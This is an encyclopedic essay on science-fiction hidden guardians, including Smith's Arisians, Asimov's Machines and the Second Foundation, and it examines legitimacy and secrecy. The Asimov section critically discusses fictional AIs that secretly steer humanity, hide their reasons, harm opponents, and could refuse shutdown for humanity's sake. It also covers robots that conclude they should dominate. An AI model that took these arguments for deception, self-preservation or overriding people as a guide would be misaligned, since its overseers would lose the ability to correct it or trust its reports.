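# How characters in science fiction react when they discover a hidden guardian

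## What a hidden guardian is and what counts as discovering one

A hidden guardian, in science fiction, is a power that steers a people, or one person, for what it believes is their good, and conceals its existence, its steering or its purpose from them. The guardian may be a race of aliens, a society of human adepts, a set of machines or a television producer. The people it steers are the guided, and exposure is the point at which some or all of them learn that something has been steering them. Exposure is central to stories by Isaac Asimov, Iain M. Banks, Arthur C. Clarke and Orson Scott Card, to the television series *Westworld*, and to the films *The Truman Show* (1998) and *The Village* (2004). Some characters in these works accept the guardian, while others hunt it, resent it, give up, join it, overthrow it or walk away.

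A hidden guardian is a power that meets three conditions. First, it changes what those it guides do or what happens to them, rather than only watching. Second, it believes it is doing good, though it may be wrong about what is good for anyone. Third, it conceals something. A power that everybody can see still qualifies if nobody knows what it is really doing.

### Secret Masters and Secret Guardians

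The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Secret Masters* covers the broader category these stories belong to. Secret Masters are small, anonymous and implausibly powerful groups, sometimes single individuals, who control or manipulate the world without its knowledge. The entry treats them as a familiar form of the genre's paranoia. Benevolent Secret Masters are often called Secret Guardians.

The idea is older than science fiction magazines. Helena Blavatsky, who taught the occult doctrine of Theosophy, claimed that Hidden Masters in Tibet had told her the secret history of the world. Robert A. Heinlein's "Lost Legacy" (1941) put a similar community at Mount Shasta in California and gave its members psychic powers. In C. S. Lewis's *That Hideous Strength* (1945), a small company defends Logres, the hidden heart of Britain, against a caricature of science.

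Hidden guardians are close to another type, the pariah elite. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Pariah Elite* defines this as a specially gifted minority that other people distrust, fear or persecute, whereas the existence of Secret Masters is generally unknown. Asimov's Second Foundation, a hidden group of mind-controllers, changes from Secret Masters to a pariah elite during the 1953 novel *Second Foundation* and then regains its secrecy, so exposure can be temporary.

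But these labels are used loosely. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Energy Beings* describes E. E. Smith's Arisians as benevolent and as Secret Masters in the same sentence. The three conditions are a better test than the labels, and some awkward cases show where those conditions make a difference.

The alien rulers in the film *They Live* (1988) steer people and conceal it, but they do not mean well, so they are secret tyrants. C. M. Kornbluth's "The Marching Morons" (1951) is less clear-cut. A few intelligent people wear themselves out looking after a vast population of unintelligent people, until a man from the twentieth century corrupts them and they turn to mass killing to escape the work. They begin as something close to guardians but do not remain so, so the second condition has to hold over time, not just at the start. The title characters of Avram Davidson's *Masters of the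 Maze* (1965) are benevolent in theory but reluctant to intervene. To the extent that they do nothing, they fail the first condition.

### The Arisians

Smith's Lensman novels, which began as magazine serials in 1937, combine most of the remaining hard cases in one plot. *Triplanetary* (Smith, 1948) starts about two billion years ago, when the Arisians, an ancient race with great powers of mind, meet the Eddorians, an equally ancient race who want only power. The Arisians cannot kill the Eddorians, so they erase the Eddorians' memory of the meeting and spend the following ages building a weapon.

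The Elders of Arisia plan to use a civilisation as their weapon against the Eddorians. They reason that only mental force can destroy the Eddorians, and that only an organisation like the Galactic Patrol, an interstellar police force that does not yet exist, can generate enough of it. No Arisian will ever be able to lead the attack, so the Arisians must bring about a race that can. This race will afterwards replace them as guardians of Civilization. On four planets, including Earth, they establish bloodlines and encourage matings that concentrate the traits they want.

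The Arisians hide their existence from the Eddorians, who would otherwise build countermeasures. They also hide the truth from the people they guide. Smith (1965) explains in *Second Stage Lensmen* that the knowledge would give any mind below the "third level" of intelligence an inferiority complex, and the Patrol would then fail as a weapon. This second reason primarily protects the Arisians' plan, although it sounds like tenderness towards the people they guide.

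The Arisians count as hidden guardians only if "their good" in the definition means the good of all the guided together over a very long time. Their Elders announce that four young civilisations, which the Eddorians have noticed or soon will, must be allowed to fall. When a younger Arisian named Eukonidor begins to protest, the Elders answer that the general level of mind keeps rising, with each peak and each valley higher than the one before it. This is little comfort to people who live in a valley, as the people of Atlantis do. A reader who thinks that a guardian must do right by each person it steers could fairly exclude the Arisians.

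The Eddorians, a clear example of the secret tyrant, also steer the same planets in secret, through layers of subordinates. They differ from the Arisians in motive, which the people being guided cannot observe. Someone on Earth who noticed that history was too orderly to be accidental could not tell which of the two powers was responsible, or even that there were two.

There is also an open benevolent ruler, the Galactic Council, which governs Civilization in full view. A hundred planets belong to it early on, a thousand after ten years and a million after a century, and none has ever withdrawn. The Council itself conceals nothing, so it is not a hidden guardian. But it is part of the apparatus that the Arisians need, and its members all wear the Lens, a telepathic badge from Arisia. An honest government can thus serve a hidden guardian without its members knowing.

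Mentor of Arisia, a fusion of four Arisian minds, most resembles the visible ruler with a hidden purpose. Virgil Samms, who founds the Patrol, travels to Arisia, meets Mentor and receives the first Lens from him. The Lensmen therefore know that the Arisians exist and help, but not what the help is for. Clarke's Overlords, who govern Earth from ships that everyone can see, fit the description better, because Mentor is more a patron than a ruler. Both still meet the definition, since a guardian only has to hide its purpose.

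*Children of the Lens* (Smith, 1947) shows how little the favoured few learn. The novel opens with a sealed report by Christopher "Kit" Kinnison, one of five siblings who are the final product of the breeding programme. Only a third-level mind can open the report, and perhaps not for ten million years. Kit writes that his father Kimball, the greatest Lensman of his generation, has never suspected that the Eddorians exist or known the real reason for the Patrol. Kimball once fought a mental duel with a disguised Eddorian. Mentor won it for him, then encouraged him to believe that he had killed an insane Arisian unaided. The Lensmen therefore know less of the truth than Kit does, and also hold some false beliefs that Mentor encouraged.

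### How discoveries differ

Discoveries of a hidden guardian can differ greatly depending on who learns of it. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), a single expert, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin, works out what the machines are doing. In Smith, a family of five finds out, and in the third season of *Westworld* (2020), the general public learns through a leak. A lone discoverer, unlike a whole population, must decide whether to tell the others, and her reaction is partly a response to having to make that decision.

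How a character discovers the guardian also matters. In Smith, an Arisian points out that a rigid statistical analysis would show that events on the four planets cannot be due to chance, and that a mind of even moderate ability could then deduce the Arisians almost completely. The Elders concede this, and can only reply that such a discovery is unlikely before they are ready for it and that they know which signs to watch for. A few pages later, Talmonides, the chief psychologist of Atlantis, comes close to a similar deduction about the opposing side, the Eddorians. He feeds reports of worldwide unrest into a calculating machine and is tempted to think that a carefully laid plan lies behind it, but drops the idea because the factions are too evenly matched for any of them to profit. He is looking for a plotter among the nations and does not consider the Eddorian who has just taken charge of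 Earth.

Characters who infer that a hidden guardian exists usually learn that something is steering them, but not why. A guardian that confesses also gives its reasons, but the characters must decide how far to trust its account. A leak gives them evidence that the guardian did not choose to release. An accident may reveal very little, as when a studio lamp falls out of a clear sky at the start of *The Truman Show*, and the character has to work out the rest.

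A character may also discover only part of what a guardian has done. At the start of Smith's novel, Kimball Kinnison sits at breakfast with his wife Clarrissa and goes through six things that have been bothering him. Mentor once told him that only his descendants would be ready for what he was groping towards. When the couple asked whether they might marry, Mentor replied that the marriage was "necessary", a word that troubled Clarrissa at the time. Kimball concludes, correctly, that their son will have to fight the real enemy, whom he could never reach himself. He does not conclude that the Arisians had been breeding his ancestors for this purpose, though he has a strong clue, so his reaction that morning is only to the part he has discovered.

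Whether those being guided can still refuse also matters. A planet that dislikes the Galactic Council can presumably leave. Kit cannot refuse his parents' marriage, his inherited powers or his yearly treatments on Arisia, because all of that is over by the time he writes. He could only have declined to fight, which would have left the Eddorians in place. When someone has no way out, staying calm is weak evidence of approval. Some guardians can also undo the discovery, as the Arisians did when they wiped the Eddorians' memories, which leaves the discoverer little time to refuse anything.

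### Accepted and deserved legitimacy

A ruler can be legitimate in two senses, and the stories make them easy to confuse. A ruler has accepted legitimacy when people believe the ruler has the right to rule them, and deserved legitimacy when the ruler actually has that right, whatever people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the first idea to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a regime is legitimate when its participants have a certain faith in it, whether from tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its legality. Most political philosophers use the word in the second, normative sense.

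The same entry illustrates the work of the philosopher Joseph Raz with a teacher who sets homework and expects her say-so to be a reason for doing it. The example can also show the distinction. Suppose a stranger walks into the classroom and sets an exercise, and the pupils do it because they take him for the new teacher. They accept him as legitimate, although he has no right to set them work. If the real teacher arrives the next day and nobody believes her because she looks about nineteen, she still has that right, even though the pupils don't accept it.

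A guardian whose existence nobody suspects has no accepted legitimacy, because nobody holds any belief about it. People can accept it only once it is exposed. Whether it deserves legitimacy is harder to settle, and theories differ. On Raz's view, an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. He has in mind a subject who accepts directives as binding and tries to follow them. The Arisians see further than anyone on Earth, which counts in their favor, but they work through bloodlines and planted hunches and issue no directives to accept. Bernard Williams asked for more than Raz, holding that a state must provide security and the conditions for cooperation and must also justify how it provides them. A power that has to stay hidden will struggle to give that justification. The publicity condition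 reflects the same worry, requiring that a rule's justification still hold when the people who live under the rule know about it.

A character's reaction is not direct evidence of either kind of legitimacy. Accepted legitimacy is a fact about what a population believes, and a character is one invented person. Behaviour also doesn't reveal belief very reliably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Weber distinguished faith in an order from obedience out of habit or self-interest. A character may stop resisting a guardian they still consider a usurper, or rage at one while accepting that it was right.

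As for deserved legitimacy, the class did not give the stranger a right to set homework by obeying him. Smith's foreword to *Second Stage Lensmen* makes this mistake when it treats the fact that no planet ever withdrew as a sufficient description of the Council's government. The planets stayed without knowing what the Patrol was for, so their loyalty is good evidence of how they felt about the visible government but has no bearing on the hidden one.

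Two further problems arise inside the fiction. The first is that the guardian may have made the person who approves of it. Kit writes, without complaint, that he and his sisters only did the work for which they were developed and trained, and it is hard to tell whether his calm is a result of that training. The second is that the author decides the facts. Kit states that the truth would destroy the Patrol and Civilization, and that any reader able to open his report will find this obvious. Within the report this is only an assertion, and his father never gets to prove him wrong. A reaction can still offer a reason, such as "you lied to me" or "we would have died without you", which a reader can test against a case the author did not invent.

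Most of the best-known works contain more than one reaction, so the usual sorting into acceptance (Asimov), resentment (Banks) and resignation (Clarke) is only a fair first approximation. Asimov also wrote *The End of Eternity* (1955), whose hero helps to abolish the guardians he works for. Clarke's Earth has an organised protest movement. Even at the Kinnisons' breakfast table, where the guardian has barely been revealed, Kimball calls their son's task a Lensman's load and accepts it. Clarrissa cries out against it, agrees that it must be, and a minute later asks why they had to be Lensmen at all.

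## Acceptance: Susan Calvin's argument for the Machines

Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, a 1950 collection of linked stories, ends with Susan Calvin discovering a hidden guardian and being glad of it. The last story, "The Evitable Conflict", takes place in 2052, when four enormous computers called the Machines, one for each region of the Earth, plan the world's economy. The Machines' existence is public and most people follow their instructions, but nobody knows the purpose behind some of those instructions.

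The Machines count as robots, so Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics bind them. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless that would break the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that would break either of the others.

### The errors and Byerley's theory

Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, invites the robot psychologist Susan Calvin to his study because the economy has started to go slightly wrong. World Steel has overproduced by twenty thousand long tons. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mines at Almaden in Spain are producing too little mercury, and a hydroponics plant at Tientsin in China has laid men off. None of this does much damage, and the surplus steel would cover only a few days of world demand. But the Machines are not supposed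 to make mistakes, and Byerley fears the world will go back to war if they fail.

Byerley has already tried the obvious checks. Vincent Silver, research director of the company that builds the Machines, told him that they correct themselves and that no human could inspect one anyway. Mathematicians had used one brain to help them design a more complicated one, and had repeated this for ten steps. Byerley and Silver then asked a Machine to explain the steel figures, and it replied that the matter "admits of no explanation".

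Byerley next tours the four regions. Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region, rules out false data because a Machine rejects any figure that doesn't fit the rest of its data. If someone gave a Machine an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit for Iowa, it would refuse to answer. Byerley concludes that the Machines give correct answers and that somebody is ignoring them.

Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a small anti-Machine organisation with powerful members. They include five directors of World Steel; Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal when a cave-in delayed it; and Rama Vrasayana, whose iodine plant failed after a more efficient rival opened in the same city. Byerley thinks they are wrecking the economy a little at a time to destroy public faith in the Machines. He wants to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts and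 make every executive swear that he does not belong to it. He admits that this would take away some basic civil liberties.

Calvin remarks that these men have all done badly. Byerley replies that this is natural, because anyone who ignores the Machines gets worse results, and the saboteurs are willing to accept them. Calvin thinks the Machines arranged the losses.

### Why disobedience changes nothing

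Her inference depends on the Machines correcting for disobedience. Every departure from a Machine's instructions becomes part of the data for the next problem, so it learns how far each executive tends to stray and in which direction. Suppose the best output for a steelworks is 100,000 tons, and its director always makes 5,000 more than the Machine tells him to. The Machine tells him to make 95,000, and he makes 100,000.

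If this is how the Machines work, sabotage can't explain the errors, because the Machines would have cancelled it out. Byerley has already accepted that they don't miscalculate and that nobody can feed them false data. Calvin concludes that the errors are deliberate, and each has somewhat reduced an opponent's influence. Vrasayana now works as an engineer in the rival plant, with less responsibility and pay. Villafranca has resigned. The northern company that ran the Almaden mines is selling them to a group of Spaniards, and Calvin expects the directors of World Steel to lose power next. She warns Byerley that he will keep running into trouble if he tries to ban the Society.

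The argument has a gap, because a Machine can only correct for disobedience it can predict. A director who tossed a coin each month, or who had always disobeyed and suddenly stopped, would be harder to allow for. Villafranca insists he followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer was different the first time. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, assumes Villafranca is making excuses. On Calvin's theory, Villafranca may well be telling the truth, in which case a Machine gave an engineer figures that caused a cave-in, though Ngoma says nobody died, as far as he remembers.

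Byerley objects that Calvin is guessing, and she agrees, though she says her guess is based on a lifetime's experience with robots. The evidence fits both theories, since each predicts that members of the Society will lose money. The Machine's refusal to explain itself can also be read in two ways. Silver thought it might be unable to admit that its answer could harm anyone, while Calvin takes it to mean that the explanation itself would do harm. Byerley could try his ban, but its failure wouldn't prove Calvin right, because powerful men can obstruct a government without the Machines' help.

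### Calvin's case

Calvin also wants Byerley to leave the Machines alone, and even to be pleased about them. Her reasons come down to four claims:

1. Because a Machine works for everyone, its First Law protects humanity as a whole.
2. Losing the Machines is the likeliest cause of serious harm to humanity, so they must protect themselves for humanity's sake.
3. Humans don't know what their ultimate good is, and the Machines do.
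4. Mankind never had a say in its own future, so it has lost nothing.

Calvin rewrites the First Law so that it forbids a Machine to harm humanity as a whole, or to let humanity be harmed by doing nothing. This is nearly the Zeroth Law, on which Asimov's robot Daneel acts in later novels. But the law that the engineers built in protects "a human being", and in "Feminine Intuition" (1969), collected in *The Complete Robot*, Calvin says that this means any human being and that a robot makes no distinction between one person and another. A Machine that ruins Vrasayana for the benefit of everyone else has made a distinction. Calvin answers that a Machine can harm a person only minimally, and only to save a greater number. Anyone who plans for billions of people has to make some trade like this. But here the Machine alone decides how much harm is minimal, and Vrasayana cannot appeal because he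 doesn't know that it decided anything.

**The Machines' survival.** Byerley agrees, unwillingly, that destroying the Machines would cause the worst economic disruption. The Three Laws normally rank self-preservation below obedience. But if he is right, a Machine's survival protects humanity and so falls under the First Law, which outranks obedience, and a Machine could refuse an order to shut down. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* objects that humanity's good has come to mean the survival of the Machines and their growing control of the economy, and that executives who want economic freedom are, in effect, cast as parasites. Any ruler who had made himself hard to replace could use Calvin's argument to defend himself. Ngoma, at least, thinks his region could manage without the Machines, though perhaps more slowly and less well. And if Calvin is right, the Society did not cause the errors that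 Byerley blames on it, and the Machines are punishing its members for what they might do.

Calvin argues that people don't know what is best for them. They might, she suggests, be best off in a farming society with a smaller population, or in complete urbanisation, a caste system or anarchy, but they would resist any of these because they think whatever they are used to is good. She has a point about habit, but if nobody knows what the ultimate good is, nobody can tell whether the Machines have it right. Earlier, she described them as specialised calculators with extremely limited functions. Mackenzie had given Byerley an example. Expert buyers grade cotton by pulling and feeling a tuft and listening to it crackle, and since they can't explain how they do it, nobody can give the Machine the data. Ngoma recalled a labour shortage in Mexico that arose because too few women lived near the site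 and no one had thought to give the Machine data about sex. The Machines could be missing a good deal else about what people want.

Byerley protests that, on Calvin's account, the Society is right and mankind has lost its say in its future. Calvin replies that mankind never really had one, because climate, war and economic forces that it didn't understand had always decided matters. Byerley's opening speech supports her, since it described centuries of wars over dynasties, religion and empire that settled nothing and faded away once circumstances changed. But people had some influence over these forces, because they could learn to irrigate fields and make treaties. The Machines can also identify their opponents and arrange for them to lose their jobs, which climate can't do. Calvin says that no one can stop the Machines, because they will deal with any opponent as they are dealing with the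 Society.

Even if all four claims are true, they show only that the Machines produce good results. Most of the Machines' instructions seem to pass Raz's test for a justified authority. Byerley says that people follow them because they know it is the wisest course. The same isn't true of the figures that Villafranca claims to have followed, if the Machine meant them to go wrong.

### Secrecy to spare people's feelings

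Byerley asks how an explanation could harm anyone. Calvin answers that knowing the truth "may make us unhappy and may hurt our pride", and that a Machine must not make us unhappy. She is treating hurt feelings as a harm under the First Law. She made the same argument years earlier, in the preceding story, "Evidence", about an ideal robot politician. She says he would leave office after a decent term because he couldn't hurt humans by letting them know that a robot had ruled them.

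People often have good reason to keep quiet to spare each other's feelings, but the Machines are keeping quiet about what they themselves have done. A thief could use the same reasoning to hide a theft from his victim, since the truth would only upset her, and the more he had stolen, the stronger his reason for silence would be.

Calvin also gives a second, more practical reason for the secrecy. The Machines would lead us to a better form of society "preferably without telling us", since we would otherwise fight the change. If the Machines cared only about feelings, they could tell the people who would rather know, but Byerley asked directly and got no explanation. Smith's Arisians kept their secret for a similar mix of reasons.

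Calvin's own reaction also counts against her prediction, because she believes she knows the truth and it doesn't make her unhappy. It does upset Byerley, but he hears it from her. The Machine's tact wasn't very effective either, since its refusal to explain the steel figures gave Calvin one of her best clues. A dull, plausible excuse might have ended the inquiry.

### Who accepts

Byerley, who holds public office, gives "How horrible!" as his final answer to Calvin's theory. Calvin replies "Perhaps how wonderful!" and says that all conflicts are now avoidable and only the Machines inevitable. She is almost seventy, has spent her life with robots, and told Byerley in "Evidence" that she likes them considerably better than human beings. She holds no public office, and she accepts the Machines in a private room, based on a guess. Villafranca and Vrasayana, whom the Machines' policy harmed,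 never hear the theory.

Neither Calvin nor Byerley tells the public what the Machines are doing in 2052. Five years later, in the interview that frames the book, Calvin tells a journalist whose news agency could reach three billion people. She doesn't seem worried about hurting their pride. The journalist narrates the book, but Asimov never shows how the world takes the news, so the only approval readers see is that of one expert, Calvin.

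She also tells the journalist that she thinks Byerley was a robot, though nobody can prove it because he had his body atomised when he died. If she is right, the only human in the room approved of the Machines, and the character who was horrified by them was himself a robot who had hidden this from the people who elected him.

In March 2026, Deseret News read the story as one in which the Machines decide they must take control of humanity to protect it, and Asimov leaves readers to choose between "wonderful" and "horrible". This reading is mostly fair, although it leaves out Calvin's "perhaps" and doesn't mention that she gets the last word. Asimov Reviews finds Byerley only vaguely disturbed, which seems to understate his unease.

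Readers have some reason to distrust Calvin's conclusion. The sociologist Robert Dingwall argues in *Isaac Asimov's Critique of Algorithmic Thinking* (Social Science Space, 2025) that Asimov generally sets up rule-governed schemes to subvert them. Asimov doesn't openly subvert the Machines here, but he may hint at doubt by having the fire in Byerley's study go out as soon as Calvin finishes speaking.

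### The Machines withdraw

Asimov returned to the Machines in "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), also in *The Complete Robot*. The story is set more than a century after Calvin's death. Keith Harriman, who now directs research at the company that built the Machines, tells a robot called George Ten that they "phased themselves out" after solving the ecological problems that threatened human society. They had reasoned that if they stayed, they would become a crutch to mankind. This would harm human beings, so the First Law required them to go.

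In Harriman's account, the Machines left because dependence was bad for people, though nobody had asked them to go. He doesn't mention any right of people to run their own affairs, so the decision was still paternalistic rather than one in favour of human self-determination.

The Machines' withdrawal supports Calvin's argument in one respect, since rulers who wanted power for its own sake would probably not have given it up. But it also means she was wrong to call the Machines inevitable, and that their survival served humanity only for a time. If they knew best, as she believed, they were right to leave, and human independence was worth more than she thought. However, Asimov wrote this twenty-four years later and replaced the economic crisis the Machines had to solve with an ecological one, so it is better evidence of how he had come to see Calvin's argument than of what the Machines of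 1950 would have done.

Harriman thinks the Machines were wrong to withdraw, because it reinforced people's fear that robots would turn on their makers. He has a failing company to save, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he is right that the public shows little gratitude. When the company's owner reminds a senior official, Gunnar Eisenmuth, of what the Machines did, Eisenmuth replies that it was a long time ago and gives the company two years.

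Harriman built George Ten to judge which human beings deserve obedience, and he secretly asks it how to make people accept robots. George Ten suggests starting with small robot birds and insects that nobody could fear, and Harriman soon thinks of the plan as his own. By the end, George Ten and a second robot, George Nine, have concluded that they count as human beings under the Three Laws, that they are fitter than the rest, and that robots like them must one day dominate.

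Calvin trusts the Machines because the Three Laws bind them. The same Laws bind the two Georges. Harriman sees only good advice from them and doesn't know its purpose.

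## Pursuit, then approval: Asimov's Foundation saga

Susan Calvin told only one man what she had worked out about the Machines, but in Asimov's Foundation stories, which began in 1942, a whole nation learns that it has hidden guardians. A few of its scientists set out to catch them. In the novels Asimov added from 1982, after a gap of three decades, another man from the same nation finds a more powerful guardian behind the old ones and approves of it.

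### The Seldon Plan

Hari Seldon is a mathematician in the last days of a Galactic Empire. He invents psychohistory, a statistical science for predicting and steering very large populations, and calculates that the Empire will fall and thirty thousand years of barbarism will follow. He can't save the Empire, but he devises the Seldon Plan to cut the dark age to about a thousand years, after which a second and better empire will take over.

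Psychohistory treats people roughly as physics treats a gas. Nobody can say where a single molecule will go next, but the pressure of the whole gas is easy to predict. The method needs a very large population that doesn't know what it predicts, because people, unlike molecules, can read a forecast and decide to prove it wrong. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Psychohistory* notes that the plot of the original trilogy depends on the population's ignorance.

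Seldon guides people by arranging their circumstances. He settles a colony of scientists, the First Foundation, on Terminus, a planet at the edge of the galaxy, on the pretext that they will write an encyclopedia. He then leaves them to face a series of crises. Salvor Hardin, the colony's first mayor, works out that each crisis closes off options until only one remains. He reasons that the crisis hasn't arrived while he still has a choice, so he waits. Seldon only needs the colonists to do what anyone would do in their position, so they don't have to obey him or even agree with him.

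People on Terminus know that there is a Plan and that it ends well for them, but not what it contains. In *Isaac Asimov's FOUNDATION Novels*, a hostile Marxist reading of the trilogy, Charles Elkins points out that Seldon allowed no psychologists on Terminus and wanted to work only with "blind mobs". One informed person does little harm to the Plan. In *Foundation and Empire* (1952), an old patrician explains psychohistory to Bel Riose, an imperial general at war with the Foundation, and tells him that he will lose however he uses his free will, but Riose fights on and loses.

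Seldon also set up a Second Foundation, a small group of psychologists who are the trilogy's hidden guardians. He described its location only as the other end of the galaxy. Its members watch over and correct the Plan, and they have learned to read and alter other people's emotions.

### Why the Second Foundation hides

Asimov explains the Second Foundation's secrecy in the eighth chapter of *Second Foundation* (1953). The First Speaker, who leads the group, is questioning a student who may succeed him. He shows the student the main part of the Plan. A black cube called the Prime Radiant projects it in tiny print onto two walls, each thirty feet long and ten feet high. The student takes it for a finished work of art. The First Speaker tells him that it was only the best Seldon's generation could do, and that over a dozen generations have since added changes in red. Anyone who proposes a change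 must defend it against a merciless attack, with five boards checking the mathematics, and then face another examination two years later.

The Second Foundation examines its plans more carefully than most governments do, but nobody from Terminus sits on the boards that check the Plan. The student also explains that the Second Foundation will supply the next empire's ruling class, so everyone who checks the Plan belongs to the group it will put in power.

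The First Speaker then asks why the Second Foundation has to stay hidden. The student answers that the laws of psychohistory are statistical and hold only while individuals act at random. If a sizable group learned key details of the Plan, they would act on that knowledge and no longer be perfectly predictable. The First Speaker calls this answer "quite incomplete" because it explains why the Plan must be secret, but not why the Second Foundation must be. He says society "would resent a ruling class of psychologists", fear it, and fight it.

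The student has already explained that a civilisation based on mental science won't arise by itself, because very few people could lead it and its benefits are hard to see. The student adds that it would amount to a "benevolent dictatorship of the mentally best", which everyone else would resent and which could last only if force reduced the rest of mankind to the level of brutes. The Second Foundation finds this repugnant, so it plans to spend another six hundred years preparing mankind to accept the same rulers peacefully.

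The two reasons are distinct, though easily confused. The student's reason is that exposure would make the forecasts wrong. This would be a problem even if everybody adored the Plan, because an enthusiast who knows that his side will win the next war may not bother to train for it. The First Speaker's reason is that people would object to who was going to rule them, even if publicity did not affect the forecasts.

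The two reasons also call for different amounts of secrecy. To protect its forecasts, the Second Foundation could announce its existence and aims and ask permission to keep only the equations secret. Patients in a drug trial similarly agree not to know whether they are getting the drug or a sugar pill. This arrangement would not deal with the resentment. The psychologists expect people to say no, so they don't ask. If people do accept them six hundred years later, it will be because the Plan prepared them to. That would be manufactured assent, or approval produced by the power it is supposed to justify.

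The student remarks that his teachers never stressed the point about resentment. The First Speaker replies that nobody has ever raised it in class. So the guardians keep the more awkward reason even from their own trainees until the trainees are close to taking charge.

Some knowledge helps the Plan, which also weakens the argument from method. Later in the novel, the planet Kalgan goes to war with the Foundation. Kalgan's forces believe in Seldon and expect to lose, while the Foundation's forces keep fighting after early defeats because they expect to win. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mentions that Donald Kingsbury challenged the assumption of ignorance in *Psychohistorical Crisis* (2001), an unauthorised sequel with the names changed.

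### The hunt on Terminus

The Mule, a mutant who can control emotions, conquers the First Foundation. Psychohistory couldn't foresee him because it doesn't deal with individuals. To stop him, the Second Foundation has to reveal its existence and, worse in the First Speaker's view, some of its power. After that, the people on Terminus act on the knowledge that somebody is watching them. Elkins finds a pervading fatalism in the trilogy and thinks all resistance only confirms the Plan, but at this point the guardians put the Plan's chance of success at 21.4 percent.

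People on Terminus are divided over the Second Foundation. The First Speaker says that they hate and envy its supposed superiority but rely on it for protection. During the war with Kalgan, a reporter asks a volunteer on a Foundation warship whether he is counting on the Second Foundation, and he replies, "Well, doesn't everyone?" Fourteen-year-old Arcadia Darell writes in a school essay that those who think the Second Foundation is dangerous have no evidence, only vague fears.

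Her father, Toran Darell, an expert on brain waves, is one of the people she means. In a passage that Elkins quotes, he feels that he can live only by fighting an enemy who has taken away his dignity by controlling his destiny. He thinks the enemy has turned the universe into "a hateful and deadly chess game". He objects to being controlled, not to the Plan's goal of an empire with his own people at its centre.

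Darell gathers four other men. One of them, a young researcher called Pelleas Anthor, insists on recording everyone's brain waves before he will talk. The recordings can show a "tamper plateau", a sign that somebody has interfered with a person's emotions. The group sends Homir Munn, a nervous librarian with a stammer, to search the Mule's old records on Kalgan.

Munn comes back fluent and confident, and announces that there is no Second Foundation and never was. Anthor notices that the stammer has gone, and a recording confirms that someone has altered Munn's mind. Munn protests that he doesn't feel any different, then decides that his friends are planning to kill him, and Anthor knocks him out. Sci Phi Journal's *Revisiting the Foundation Trilogy* (2017) describes a scene in which the Mule tells one of his subjects that the man's actions are only the product of mental manipulation. Unlike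 Munn, the man replies that he knows he is enslaved, but he goes on professing his loyalty.

Anthor argues that the guardians must live on Kalgan. Darell has another theory, based on a message from his daughter Arcadia, who had followed Munn to Kalgan and then fled to Trantor, the ruined imperial capital. Her message was "A circle has no end." The galaxy is roughly a disc and Terminus lies on its rim, so anyone who follows the rim in search of the other end will arrive back at Terminus. Darell concludes that the guardians live on Terminus itself.

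Darell has also built a device that produces Mental Static, a rapidly shifting field that shields people's minds from outside control. At high intensity it should cause terrible pain, but only to people who have the extra sense, just as a blinding light does nothing to a blind man. Darell gives Anthor a dummy control, then switches on a real one. Anthor shrieks and falls to the floor. He confesses, and the Foundation rounds up the others on Terminus, fifty men and women in all.

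Law & Liberty's *Foundation's Dark Future* reads the hunt as a sign that the Foundation has become totalitarian, with scientists torturing dissenters. The word "dissenters" is a poor fit for agents of a secret power that alters people's minds. But Darell does use an untested weapon that he expects to cause unendurable pain, and his side has begun inspecting brains as a condition of trust. Someone who hunts mind-readers has to be concerned with what is happening in everyone's mind, including his friends' and his daughter's.

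### The guardians lose on purpose

In the last chapter, the First Speaker goes over the results with his student. The Second Foundation is on Trantor and always has been. Seldon was a social scientist, and by "the other end" he meant the capital, the social opposite of a poor and barely civilised frontier. The hunt went as the guardians intended. They wanted Terminus to be certain it had found and destroyed them, so that it would again leave them out of its calculations. The fifty captives knew they faced death or life imprisonment. The First Speaker calls them martyrs and says a smaller number wouldn't have convinced anyone.

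The guardians even chose when to be defeated. Terminus would have panicked if it had destroyed its protectors before the war with Kalgan, and a year after winning the war it might have been less confident. Mental Static is still a danger to the guardians, but they expect Terminus to lose interest in a weapon it has no one to use on, and to have nearly forgotten it in a century.

Munn thought the Second Foundation didn't exist, Anthor put it on Kalgan, and Darell put it on Terminus. All three theories kept people away from Trantor. Darell came close to the truth after the arrests, when he asked Arcadia how she had known and she said that it just came to her. He told her that intuition is suspicious where the Second Foundation is concerned, and asked to record her brain waves. The result was normal, and they both relaxed.

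The recording was accurate, but it couldn't show Darell whether the Second Foundation had altered Arcadia's mind. A tamper plateau appears only when someone has removed an existing emotional bias. The Second Foundation can add a bias without leaving a trace, and a newborn has no earlier bias to remove. The Second Foundation had shaped Arcadia's mind soon after her birth on Trantor. Its agent Anthor had made sure that Darell knew all about tamper plateaus.

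No hunter in Darell's position can fully trust his own mind. He would have felt equally sure of victory whether he had beaten the guardians or been fooled by them. Instruments are some help, since they did catch the change in Munn. But somebody has to decide which instrument to use and when to stop checking, and the guardians may have influenced that decision too. Darell promised Arcadia that if she failed the test, they would leave everything behind and go to live on Trantor, which is where the guardians he was looking for lived.

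The First Speaker says that Arcadia will never know what the guardians did to her and is better off for it, because their control helped to develop a precious and intelligent personality. His argument is partly hard to answer, since there was no earlier Arcadia whose wishes they overrode, and all parents shape their babies. But the guardians shaped her so that she could plant a false clue fifteen years later, and parents don't usually have that kind of purpose. Even with the personality they gave her, Arcadia hated the idea of having been changed. When her father suggested that somebody might have done it, she was terrified and insisted that they couldn't have.

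Some readers mind on Arcadia's behalf. Joel McKinnon, who retells the trilogy in his podcast *Seldon Crisis*, finds her loss of agency a little troubling, although he thinks her decisions were at least authentic to herself. He was more upset about her grandmother Bayta, because he had hoped she was acting for herself when she stopped the Mule from finding the Second Foundation. But the First Speaker says only that it was necessary "to arrange" for Bayta to defeat the Mule. That could mean something short of controlling her, so McKinnon may not have to give up that hope.

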